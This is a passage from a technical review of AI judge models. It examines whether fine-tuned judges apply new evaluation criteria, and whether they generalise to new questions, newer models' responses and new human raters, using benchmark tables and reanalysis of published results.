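Another way to test whether a judge separates criteria is to damage one quality of a text and see which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, using 1,000 texts and 18 kinds of damage. These included spelling mistakes, deleted sentences and false facts. They worked out which of 11 criteria each kind of damage should affect and had 40 people check a sample.

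GPT-3.5 separated the criteria only partly. Spelling mistakes lowered its grammar scores by an average of 3.65 points, but also lowered its informativeness scores by 0.61. Statements that contradicted the source lowered its scores for consistency with the source by 3.68 points and for fluency by 2.80, though a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. GPT-4 was better at detecting damage but worse at lowering only the relevant scores.

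Prometheus 13B did worst of the three, "basically failing to differentiate between various aspects". Hu and colleagues suggest that its small size or its GPT-4-generated training data may be the cause. They didn't test its base model, Llama-2-Chat, so the result can't show which of these was the cause, or whether fine-tuning made any difference. It does show that Prometheus had a serious weakness that its high scores on unseen rubrics didn't reveal.

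Hu and colleagues also varied how the criteria were defined, from a bare name to a detailed description. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same with every version, which suggests it relied mainly on the name. Definitions helped more with uncommon terms such as "non-hallucination". If fine-tuned judges behave the same way, a user who gives a familiar word an unusual meaning may get scores based on the usual meaning.

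### Human verdicts that conflict

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of human verdicts on responses to questions about images. Annotators compared two responses on one criterion at a time, such as creativity, logic or efficiency. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 1,425 verdicts, and on 315 of the prompts different criteria favour different responses. Xiong and colleagues had already removed pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality, so a judge can't rely on one response being obviously better.

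Three of the fine-tuned judges they tested share a base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table compares them with that base model and with o4-mini, a general model from OpenAI that did best overall. "Verdicts differ" is the share of prompts with conflicting criteria where the judge gave different verdicts for at least one conflicting pair. "Both right" is the strict score from the example of the two messages. All figures are percentages.

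| Judge | Open-ended: accuracy | Open-ended: verdicts differ | Open-ended: both right | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: verdicts differ | Reasoning: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 55.3 | 66.1 | 25.6 |
| R1-Reward | 55.8 | 45.6 | 20.4 | 54.5 | 62.4 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 55.7 | 39.3 | 18.0 | 53.2 | 49.5 | 16.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 59.5 | 22.0 | 13.2 |
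| o4-mini | 69.7 | 64.6 | 43.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 65.8 |

UnifiedReward seems to score general quality. It was slightly more accurate than its base model on both kinds of task, but it responded much less to the criterion. On the reasoning tasks, it gave different verdicts on 22.0% of the prompts with a conflict, compared with 66.1% for the base model. This is the clearest case so far of a fine-tuned judge responding less to criteria than its base model.

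But the base model had little skill to lose. Its "both right" scores of 17.3% and 25.6% are no better than the roughly 25% expected from coin flips, so many of its differing verdicts were probably noise. Training seems to have replaced inconsistent verdicts with consistent ones about overall quality. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, since the other two judges stayed close to the base model on open-ended tasks.

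Xiong and colleagues attribute the weak results to training on overall preferences with few prompt templates. The results therefore can't be used to test Kim and colleagues' claim that training on many criteria teaches a judge to use new ones. Three other models, trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems but not trained as judges, also became less sensitive to conflicts on the reasoning tasks.

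Pluralistic accuracy, another of the benchmark's measures, is the share of prompts on which a judge gets every criterion right. On open-ended tasks, UnifiedReward scored 18.1%, nearly double its base model's 9.4%, even though it responded less to the criterion. This is possible because the criteria don't conflict on 93 of the 299 open-ended prompts. A judge that ignored the criterion but always picked the better response on those prompts would score 31.1%, close to o4-mini's 32.8%.

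### Training a judge to use the criterion

Yu and colleagues built RewardAnything to follow written principles. They wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as a preference for an encouraging tone or for language without jargon. They kept the 50 principles in their benchmark, RABench, out of the training data and took the training and test requests from different datasets, but some test principles could still be similar in meaning to training ones.

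To build RABench, Yu and colleagues instructed ten language models to follow a given principle when answering each request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm kept the longest ranking in which a minimum number of the four models, such as three, supported every pairwise preference. Two people checked each ranking, and Yu and colleagues kept the 1,002 that both considered valid, equivalent to 31,806 response pairs.

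The two annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%, as expected if each annotator approved about 85% of the rankings. The labels are thus better than raw model output, but weaker than rankings people produce from scratch, because approving a finished ranking is easier than producing one.

Yu and colleagues trained the judge with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 ranked lists, which the same kind of consensus had labelled without a human check. For each list, the judge wrote its reasoning, scored the responses and ranked them. The reward was

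r = 0.15 r_format + 0.85 r_accuracy

The accuracy part penalises serious errors more than minor ones. If three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, it penalises ranking the 2 above the 5 more than ranking the 1 above the 2.

| Judge | Pairs in the right order on RABench (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything (8B) | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B) | 71.4 |
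| Base model (Qwen3-8B) | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |
| GRM-Llama3.2 (3B) | 64.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 63.0 |

FsfairX, GRM and Skywork are ordinary reward models trained on overall preferences. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an advantage because they helped produce the labels.

The version without principles shows how well a judge can do on RABench by scoring general quality alone. It gets 67.4%, which is 17.4 points above guessing and more than half of RewardAnything's lead over guessing. This makes sense because all ten models were trying to follow the principle, and the more capable ones probably followed it better and also wrote better responses. RABench has the same weakness as Feedback Bench, though to a lesser degree.

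The same experiment is also good evidence that RewardAnything reads the principle. Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, which avoids the uncertainty in the Prometheus experiment. Without principles, the trained judge scored 3.9 points below its base model, and with them it scored 10.6 points above. Learning the labellers' general preferences can't explain that gain. Removing the reasoning step before ranking also lowered RewardAnything's accuracy, to 73.9%.

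Part of the 10.6-point advantage may still come from learning the output format. Yu and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings match. For complete rankings without ties, τ = 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs in the right order. The figures for GPT-4.1 fit this formula. The base model's accuracy of 71.3% should give a τ of 0.43, but the reported value is 0.53, which corresponds to an accuracy of 76.5%. A likely reason is that some of the base model's answers contained no usable ranking and counted as errors only in the accuracy figure. Converting RewardAnything's τ in the same way gives 82.6%, so its advantage in judging alone may be nearer 6 points.

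Each list in RABench was written for a single principle, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the judge would change its ranking if the principle changed. Pitis and colleagues come closer to testing this. They fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples from the training split of their reversal data and a general preference dataset. On the reversal test, which shares no requests with the training data, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5%. When the criterion asked for bad examples, the fine-tuned model picked the better response on 29.3% of Preference Bench pairs, down from 50.5% before fine-tuning.

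They also tested the judge on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from another research group, a source not used in its training. In this dataset, the preferred response depends on a description of what the user wants. Training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% with the description, but only from 51.6% to 51.7% without it. The improvement therefore came from better use of the description.

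## Whether the gain survives new sources of criteria, questions and responses

Pitis and colleagues' judge kept its advantage on another group's data. Users need a judge that can do this, because a new criterion rarely comes without other changes. Suppose a law firm wants a judge to check whether summaries of contracts mention every deadline. The criterion, the contracts, the model that writes the summaries and the lawyers whose opinion counts as correct are all new to the judge. Any of these changes could lower its score.

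A lower score on new sources doesn't by itself mean that the training has stopped helping, because an untuned model might also score lower on the same contracts. Prometheus and its base model both did worse on new benchmarks. The law firm needs to know the tuned model's gain over its base model on a test drawn from new sources.

### RubriX on rubrics from its own sources

The company CobuildX presented RubriX in October 2026. Paramasivam and Rajkumar, who work there, compared it on both kinds of test with untuned Qwen3-8B, the model they built it from. They had an interest in a good result, but they also report the unfavourable figures.

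To match a response to a level, RubriX uses Qwen3-8B to turn the conversation, the response and the criterion together into one list of numbers, and each level description into another. Two small networks, f for the input and g for the levels, then make the lists comparable, and the score of level k is

s_k = 100 × cos(f(x), g(ℓ_k))

Here x is the whole input, ℓ_k is the description of level k, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The probability of level k is

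p_k = exp(s_k) / Σⱼ exp(s_j)

The factor of 100 amplifies small differences in similarity. If the input has a similarity of 0.62 with one level and 0.60 with another, the first level is about 7.4 times (e²) as probable.

The usual training loss for a classifier treats all wrong levels as equally wrong. Paramasivam and Rajkumar add a second loss, the ranked probability score, that depends on how far off the judge is:

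RPS = Σₖ (P_k − 1[y ≤ k])² / (K − 1)

K is the number of levels, k runs from 1 to K − 1, P_k is the probability the judge gives to level k or lower, and y is the correct level. The term 1[y ≤ k] is 1 if y is k or lower, and 0 otherwise. If the correct level is 5, a judge that puts all its probability on 4 gets a penalty of 0.25, while one that puts it all on 1 gets a penalty of 1.

The training data have 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria, more than twice as many criteria as Prometheus had. Of these criteria, 898 came from the Feedback Collection, 1,046 were principles from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset, and 324 came from CobuildX's own synthetic data. No criterion from a public source has more than 25 examples. Training took 2.8 hours on one graphics processor.

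RubriX was 75.4% accurate on criteria held out from these sources, 25.6 points above untuned Qwen3-8B's 49.8%. Its ratings were within one level of the correct one 97.6% of the time, compared with 88.4% for Qwen3-8B. The gain can't come from learning the output format.

But 4,999 of the 6,749 test items come from the Feedback Collection, with GPT-4's intended scores as labels, and Prometheus did well on that kind of data even when trained without rubrics. Another 1,172 items come from CobuildX's synthetic data, so language models produced the labels for at least 91% of the test. CobuildX also discarded any synthetic example that an independent grader did not place at exactly the intended level, which removes ambiguous cases. Paramasivam and Rajkumar give one accuracy for the whole set and did not test RubriX without the criterion, so it is unclear how much of the 25.6-point gain comes from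 applying new criteria. They describe the result as generalisation to new criteria "of a familiar kind".

### RubriX on human labels from elsewhere

Paramasivam and Rajkumar also tested both models on six benchmarks with human labels, none of which is among the listed training sources. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and people's when ranking responses to the same input. (On QAGS, which has one summary per article, the ranking is across articles.)

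| Benchmark | What people judged | Untuned Qwen3-8B | RubriX | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Four qualities of news summaries | 0.428 | 0.483 | +0.055 |
| HealthBench | Whether replies about health meet doctors' criteria | 0.273 | 0.320 | +0.047 |
| JudgmentBench | Legal answers, against checklists and error counts | 0.002 | 0.045 | +0.043 |
| ELLIPSE | Seven qualities of English learners' essays | 0.485 | 0.515 | +0.030 |
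| QAGS | Whether an article supports a summary | 0.616 | 0.620 | +0.004 |
| BiGGen | Responses to varied requests, each with its own rubric | 0.527 | 0.434 | −0.093 |

RubriX ranks better than its base model on five of the six, but the average gain is only 0.014. The two models nearly tie on QAGS overall, but RubriX gains 0.063 on one set of summaries and loses 0.055 on the other. Each set has fewer than 240 summaries, so both differences could be due to chance.

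These correlations don't measure how much of the 25.6-point gain in accuracy disappeared, but the accuracy results also suggest a loss. Paramasivam and Rajkumar split the six benchmarks into eight sets to measure accuracy, and RubriX was the most accurate judge on none of them. Untuned Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on the legal error counts and on ELLIPSE, where it led RubriX by 1.2 points. Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each permitted answer, was the most accurate on the other six sets. RubriX had led Jev by 18.3 points on the held-out rubrics, but trailed it by 1.7 to 14.1 points on these six.

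Some of the gains are on qualities that RubriX was probably trained to judge. Coherence, for example, is rated in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. On SummEval, RubriX's correlation rose by 0.149 for coherence, about two-thirds of the total gain there, and fell by 0.026 for fluency.

Of the six, BiGGen is closest to how a user would apply a custom criterion, because every request has its own rubric. RubriX also lost most on BiGGen. Its correlation was below the base model's in all nine categories. The chance of that is about 1 in 500 if the two models were equally good and the categories were independent. Paramasivam and Rajkumar suggest that RubriX is weaker on unfamiliar styles of rubric. That explains the BiGGen result poorly, because BiGGen uses five-level rubrics like those in the Feedback Collection, and the same researcher led the work on both.

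Another limitation they describe seems more relevant, which is that RubriX never reads the response and the level descriptions together. If a level description says that the response must name a particular cause, RubriX needs to have recorded that cause from the response without seeing the description. An ordinary prompted judge reads both together, so it can look for the cause. The loss on BiGGen may therefore come from RubriX's design rather than from fine-tuning in general. Training a judge that reads both together on the same data would test this, but Paramasivam and Rajkumar did not do so.

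The base model, Qwen3-8B, could also do better than this comparison shows, because it ran with its reasoning mode switched off and had to choose a level immediately. That keeps the amounts of computation the two models use closer, but a user who could wait for an answer could let the base model reason first.

### New questions under the same criterion

The human-labelled benchmarks changed the criteria, questions, responses and raters all at once, so they can't show which change cost RubriX its advantage. Singh and colleagues kept the criterion fixed. Their prompt always told the judge to decide "based solely on logical soundness and correctness", and they measured the effect of new questions as

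QuestionGen = Acc_unseen − Acc_seen

Acc_seen is the judge's accuracy on new answers to its training questions, and Acc_unseen is its accuracy on answers to new questions. The same models wrote the answers in both cases. A verdict counts only if it is right in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

They compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge on correct evaluations written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer a correct evaluation of a pair of answers to an incorrect evaluation of the same pair. The third method combines the two. The table shows results for olympiad-style mathematics problems, with judges trained and tested on answers from the newer of two groups of models. Accuracies are percentages, and the other columns are in points.

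| Base model | Training | Training questions | New questions | QuestionGen | Gain over base model, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 46.4 | 42.2 | −4.2 | +14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 43.7 | 40.9 | −2.8 | +13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 65.2 | 59.3 | −5.9 | +31.5 |
| Ministral 8B | Supervised | 43.3 | 43.9 | +0.6 | +14.8 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | 64.7 | 59.2 | −5.5 | +30.0 |
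| Ministral 8B | Both | 67.3 | 60.9 | −6.4 | +31.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Supervised | 50.1 | 47.7 | −2.4 | +9.7 |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | 79.1 | 69.7 | −9.4 | +31.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | 81.3 | 71.1 | −10.2 | +33.1 |

Eight of the nine judges did worse on new questions, by up to 10.2 points. The untuned models scored almost the same on both sets (37.7% and 38.0% for Mistral 24B), so the new questions weren't harder. The judges probably did worse because each problem has one right answer, which a judge trained on that problem may remember. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the drops were smaller, between 1.4 and 4.5 points.

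Singh and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with new questions, and that supervised fine-tuning generalises best because its scores usually fall the least. But every judge in the table still beats its base model by at least 9.7 points on new questions. Supervised fine-tuning also had less improvement to lose, because it raised scores less on the training questions. For Mistral 24B, it added 12.4 points on training questions and 9.7 on new ones, so 78% of the improvement carried over. The share was 77% for DPO and 76% for the combination.

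A study of unseen criteria has to separate this question effect from the effect of the criterion. Suppose a judge trained to assess formality scores 80% on its training questions, but 68% when it assesses brevity, a new criterion, on new questions. If it scores 71% on formality with new questions, then the new questions account for nine of the 12 points lost and the new criterion for three. Without that formality test on new questions, a study might attribute the whole drop to the criterion.

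The size of the question effect probably depends on the criterion. Remembering an answer helps a judge model assess correctness, but there is no single right answer to remember when it assesses the brevity of a message. Other studies therefore cannot adjust their own results by subtracting the ten-point fall found in mathematics.

### Answers from newer models

Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison for responses. They sorted the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then measured how a judge trained on the weaker group's answers did on the stronger group's:

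FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

J_weak is the judge trained on weak answers, and the subscript of Acc shows whose answers the judge is grading. The value was negative for every base model and training method, so Singh and colleagues conclude that these judges don't generalise to newer models' answers.

On new mathematics questions, the nine fine-tuned judges scored an average of 3.6 points lower on answers from stronger models than on answers from weaker ones. But the three base models, which had not trained on either set of answers, scored 3.5 points lower. Almost all of the average fall therefore seems to come from the stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot, and not from the judges having trained on older answers.

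Training on newer answers still helped. When both graded strong answers, judges trained on the strong group's answers beat judges trained on the weak group's by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with an average of 4.1. A judge trained on older models' responses can therefore keep most of its lead over its base model but still score lower than one trained on newer responses. New questions and new responses can each lower a judge's score by several points even when the criterion stays the same.

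### How well untuned models apply criteria

The gain over the base model depends on how good the base model is, and small models have improved quickly. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on 3,486 yes-or-no judgments of whether a response meets one requirement, such as a condition the user set in the request. The requirements come from existing benchmarks, and people wrote or checked all of them.

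To get labels, Pan and colleagues had four strong models judge each response against its whole list of requirements. They dropped the requirements on which all four agreed and had the models judge the disputed ones again, one at a time. If the four now agreed, the item went into the easy part. If not, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' arguments, and the item went into the hard part if both reached the same verdict. The scores below are balanced accuracies in per cent, so guessing scores 50%.

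| Model | Easy part | Hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

Without any training as a judge, Qwen3-8B scored 16.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size from the previous generation. A judge built on the older model would need to gain that much just to match the untuned newer one. The best open models scored about 90% on the easy part, though strong models had at first disagreed even on those items.

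The labels limit what we can conclude from the top scores. Pan and colleagues had people check 160 of the labels, and the checkers agreed with 85% of them. The score for o3 on the hard part is also inflated, because o3 helped to make those labels.

This comparison includes only general models. It shows what performance a user can get on an arbitrary criterion without fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether judge training transfers from one criterion to another.

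### Fine-tuned judges and general models on the same benchmarks

*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing fine-tuned judges with four general models on four collections of response pairs, and found that the fine-tuned judges did not consistently do better. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of these models and for the judge that Qian and colleagues trained.

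| Model | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Judge | 55.8 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 37.8 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | Judge | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Judge | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | General | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| JudgePanel (14B) | Judge | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |

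DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model, beat all eight existing judges on three of the four benchmarks. This matters when choosing a judge, but it doesn't show that judge training failed, because most of these judges were trained from different, often much smaller models.

JudgeLRM-7B and CompassJudger-2-7B make a better comparison because both started from Qwen2.5-7B. JudgeLRM did worse than its base model on three of the four benchmarks, while CompassJudger-2 did better on all four, by 2.1 to 10.3 points. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether judges contradict themselves and found a similar contrast between two smaller judges trained from Qwen2.5-3B. The base model had an inconsistency score of 0.530. M-Prometheus-3B, a multilingual successor to Prometheus, scored 0.245, while JudgeLRM-3B barely improved, at 0.515. The average result for fine-tuned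 judges is therefore a poor guide to how any particular one will perform.

Qian and colleagues' own judge shows that a gain can survive new questions and responses. They trained Qwen3-14B to write out a discussion among several imaginary evaluators before giving its verdict. The training set had about 8,500 of these discussions, each about user conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. It included none of the requests or responses in the four benchmarks, but the judge still scored 5.1 points higher than its base model on RewardBench and 15.3 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice small errors in content despite differences in style.

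But all these benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better or correct response, which is also what the judges were trained to do. Like the consistency test, they measure general judging. They provide good evidence that gains can carry over to new questions and responses, but show almost nothing about unseen criteria.

### What changes when the raters are new

A new source also brings new raters, who may use a scale differently even when the criterion is the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, first posted in September 2026), for example, compared two models that return probabilities without writing text, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the cheaper general models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

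The Decider is the more useful of the two here because Perplexity discloses its training sources. It was fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B on 626,033 examples. These include HelpSteer2's labels, but the other benchmarks in the comparison do not appear in the list of sources. Rao and Callison-Burch checked only the names of the sources, not the individual examples. The table shows how often each model matched the human label, in per cent.

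| Dataset | Decider | Three general models |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 80.3 | 76.1–79.2 |
| HealthBench (health replies) | 75.4 | 70.4–79.6 |
| ELLIPSE (learners' essays) | 47.1 | 14.1–29.8 |
| FED (single replies) | 50.1 | 57.7–60.6 |
| FED (whole conversations) | 41.1 | 46.7–56.9 |
| HelpSteer2 (chat responses, in the Decider's training data) | 63.1 | 39.2–54.6 |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 69.5 | 65.0–71.6 |
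| USR (replies in conversations on set topics) | 60.6 | 58.8–65.6 |
| USR (replies written in character) | 57.8 | 57.8–60.6 |

The Decider did significantly better in eight of the 27 comparisons and significantly worse in five. Three of the eight wins are on HelpSteer2, whose labels it trained on. Even there, its 63.1% is not significantly better than the 60.0% that a program gets by giving every response the same scores. On the eight other datasets, it had five wins, five losses and 14 comparisons with no significant difference.

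The ELLIPSE result shows how much the raters' habits can matter. The human raters gave 36.3% of their scores at levels 4 and 5, the top two, while Jev and the three general models each gave at most 4.2% at those levels. Jev matched the label only 13.4% of the time, yet Paramasivam and Rajkumar found that it ranked these essays better than RubriX or Qwen3-8B did, with a correlation of 0.601. So Jev can apparently tell better essays from worse ones but marks them more harshly than the human raters did. The two studies used different rubric texts and samples, so the comparison is not exact.

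The two studies also differed in how they rounded labels when the average human score fell halfway between two levels, as it did for 46.8% of the ELLIPSE labels in Rao and Callison-Burch's sample. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded up, whereas Paramasivam and Rajkumar rounded down. On average, the Decider's scores were 0.46 levels too low against labels rounded up and almost exactly right against labels rounded down. A judge's measured accuracy on a new source can therefore depend on a rounding choice unrelated to how well it applies the criterion, which is a reason to report rank correlations as well.

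Other conventions may be missing from the criterion too. When the Decider was confidently wrong, the three general models gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% expected if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed rules that the criterion texts don't state. A judge can apply a rule that is missing from its prompt only if it has learned that rule from examples. Shared training data could also explain the pattern, and OpenAI's models labelled some of the data used to train the Decider.

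The Decider's main advantage is its cost. The general models cost between 18 and 357 times as much for the same judgments, so a user might choose the Decider even where it is no more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch did not set out to test unseen criteria, and the Decider may well have been trained on some of the criteria in their datasets. They also did not run untuned Qwen3.8-27B, so the Decider's results don't show how much its judge training added on any of the nine datasets.

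## Whether the choice of training data and method makes the difference

The four early judges that did badly on unfamiliar tasks all learned by imitating GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Three were each trained with one fixed criterion, and the fourth, Prometheus, with only one output format. If these choices made the judges narrow, different data or methods should produce broader ones, but such changes should help little if fine-tuning itself narrows a model.

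Developers of newer judges have changed both the training data and the training method. They usually compare their judge with other groups' judges, which have different base models, data and training methods, so a higher score doesn't show which difference mattered. To isolate the effect of one change, a researcher needs to train two judges from the same base model, with only that change between them, and test them on criteria from a source new to both. Several studies train such pairs, but few test them on criteria from a new source.

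### More varied criteria

Kim and colleagues' comparison of 12 rubrics with 1,000 could not separate the effect of the number of rubrics from that of their source. Leng and colleagues came closer with Praetor. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 947,000 evaluations in Chinese and English. Language models had written separate criteria for each question. They then trained a second version in which all questions of the same type, such as coding or writing, shared one set of criteria. The table shows averages over all their tests. A pairwise verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the two answers shown in either order.

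| Version | Pointwise tests (correlation) | Pairwise tests (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | 0.66 | 50.9 |
| Praetor | 0.76 | 65.7 |
| Criteria shared within each task type | 0.73 | 63.4 |
| No general instruction data | 0.72 | 63.5 |
| No quality filtering | 0.70 | 62.8 |

The base model's 0.66 is the average of its separate results. Question-specific criteria helped, but the version with shared criteria achieved about 70% of Praetor's gain over the base model on pointwise tests and 84% on pairwise ones. Quality filtering mattered more. The 300,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, which Leng and colleagues added to preserve that ability in the judge, mattered about as much.

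These averages don't show how much question-specific criteria help with an unseen criterion, because they include Leng and colleagues' own test sets and because some of the tests give the judge no criteria. On two outside tests, Praetor's correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.84 on Feedback Bench but only from 0.66 to 0.69 on FLASK. The larger gain is not strong evidence either, since a judge can do well on Feedback Bench without rubrics.

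Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, used far fewer examples from more sources. They pooled over 4 million examples from 45 public datasets on conversation, reasoning, factual accuracy and other subjects. They converted the examples to three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, or a verdict of true or false. They then grouped each dataset's examples by content and sampled from every group to get a varied set of 20,000.

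Where a dataset had no rubrics, the researchers used templates with three alternative wordings or had GPT-4.1 mini write a rubric. They then ran DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, on each item and kept the roughly 14,000 items on which its verdict matched the label. They trained the judge to reproduce both the reasoning and the verdict, a method known as distillation. The table shows scores before and after this training.

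| Base model | RM-Bench (%) | Feedback Bench (τ) | Coherence of summaries (τ) | Faithfulness of summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 → 75.2 | 0.66 → 0.70 | −0.04 → 0.33 | 57.3 → 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | 76.1 → 82.4 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 65.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 → 80.6 | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 75.9 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 → 81.4 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.28 → 0.37 | 72.5 → 65.8 |
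| Qwen3-14B | 81.5 → 84.0 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.31 → 0.33 | 70.2 → 68.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 79.3 → 82.5 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 64.0 → 67.3 |

All six models improved on RM-Bench, which tests general judging. They gained only 0.01 to 0.09 on Feedback Bench, the closest of the four tests to a user's own rubrics, even though the training pool included the Feedback Collection, which comes from the same source as the test.

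Four of the six judges got worse at judging faithfulness after training. The base models' scores ranged from 57.3% to 75.9%, but the trained judges all scored between 64.3% and 68.5%. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 60.4%, lower than any of the Qwen3 models before training. A judge that learns by imitation may therefore pick up its teacher's weaknesses along with its strengths.

Anugraha and colleagues say that every test item for their R3 models requires generalisation to an unseen rubric, because they generated the rubrics item by item. This method guarantees new wording at most, not new criteria. The training pool includes SummEval's coherence ratings, so coherence, at least, was a familiar criterion. Without a set of seen rubrics for comparison, nobody can calculate how R3's performance differs between seen and unseen criteria.

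They also retrained the Qwen3-14B judge with parts of the method missing. For these runs they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of extra ones. BBH here is a set of reasoning problems on which the judge gives a true-or-false verdict. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Version | RM-Bench | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned base model | 81.5 | 91.8 |
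| Full method | 83.5 | 91.9 |
| Examples chosen at random | 77.0 | 89.7 |
| No rubrics | 76.3 | 85.1 |
| No reasoning to imitate | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Pairwise examples only | 82.1 | 91.5 |
| True-or-false examples only | 81.6 | 91.0 |
| Pointwise examples only | 80.0 | 90.1 |

Whether fine-tuning helped or harmed the judge depended on the choice of training examples. The judge scored 2.0 points above its base model on RM-Bench when trained on varied examples, and 4.5 points below it when trained on random ones. But Anugraha and colleagues measured variety by the content of the requests, not by the criteria, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of varied criteria either.

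Removing the reasoning lowered scores the most. The judge scored 10.3 points below its base model on RM-Bench and 12.0 points below it on BBH. A judge that learns to answer immediately also can't reason through an item first, which the base model probably still could.

### Judges that write their own criteria

*Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ARJudge. It uses a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to write up to three questions for each request, such as whether an email politely asks for a signature. The fine-tuned model then compares two responses on each question. For countable requirements, such as a word limit, it writes and runs a short program. The untuned base model reviews this analysis and picks the better response.

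ARJudge was tested on Auto-J's test set and on LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks more polished. ARJudge's training requests came from Auto-J's data, so LLMBar is less similar to what it was trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| System | Auto-J's test | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, choosing directly | 73.8 | 52.6 |
| Untuned model writes an analysis, then reviews it | 65.6 | 63.7 |
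| The same, with its own questions | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| ARJudge | 78.5 | 68.2 |
| ARJudge without the written review | 79.6 | 63.7 |

ARJudge beat its base model by 15.6 points on LLMBar, but an untuned model gained 11.1 points by writing an analysis and then reviewing it. That model's LLMBar score fell slightly when it also wrote its own questions first. With the rest of the system held constant, fine-tuning the model that writes the questions and analysis added 9.8 points on Auto-J's test and 5.7 on LLMBar. Fine-tuning therefore helped on unfamiliar data, but most of the improvement there came from having a general model review the analysis.

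A judge like ARJudge might suit a user who doesn't know what to ask for. However, these tests only measure how well it chooses its own criteria, because none of them gives it a user's criterion to follow.

### Several output formats in one judge

Format could also limit early judges. Auto-J and CritiqueLLM support only a ten-point scale. Leng and colleagues found that on tests with a five-point scale, the two judges' scores had ordinary correlations with the labels but were far from them in value. On Leng and colleagues' own pointwise test, CritiqueLLM's scores differed from the labels by an average of 1.98 points, compared with 0.48 for Praetor.

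The obvious remedy is to train one model on several formats. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, found that this could make a judge worse and proposed merging two judges instead. They reused the 1,000 rubrics and the responses of the Feedback Collection, paired up the five responses to each instruction, and had GPT-4 write a comparison of each pair. They trained one copy of a base model to give scores and another to choose between responses, then combined the weights:

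θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

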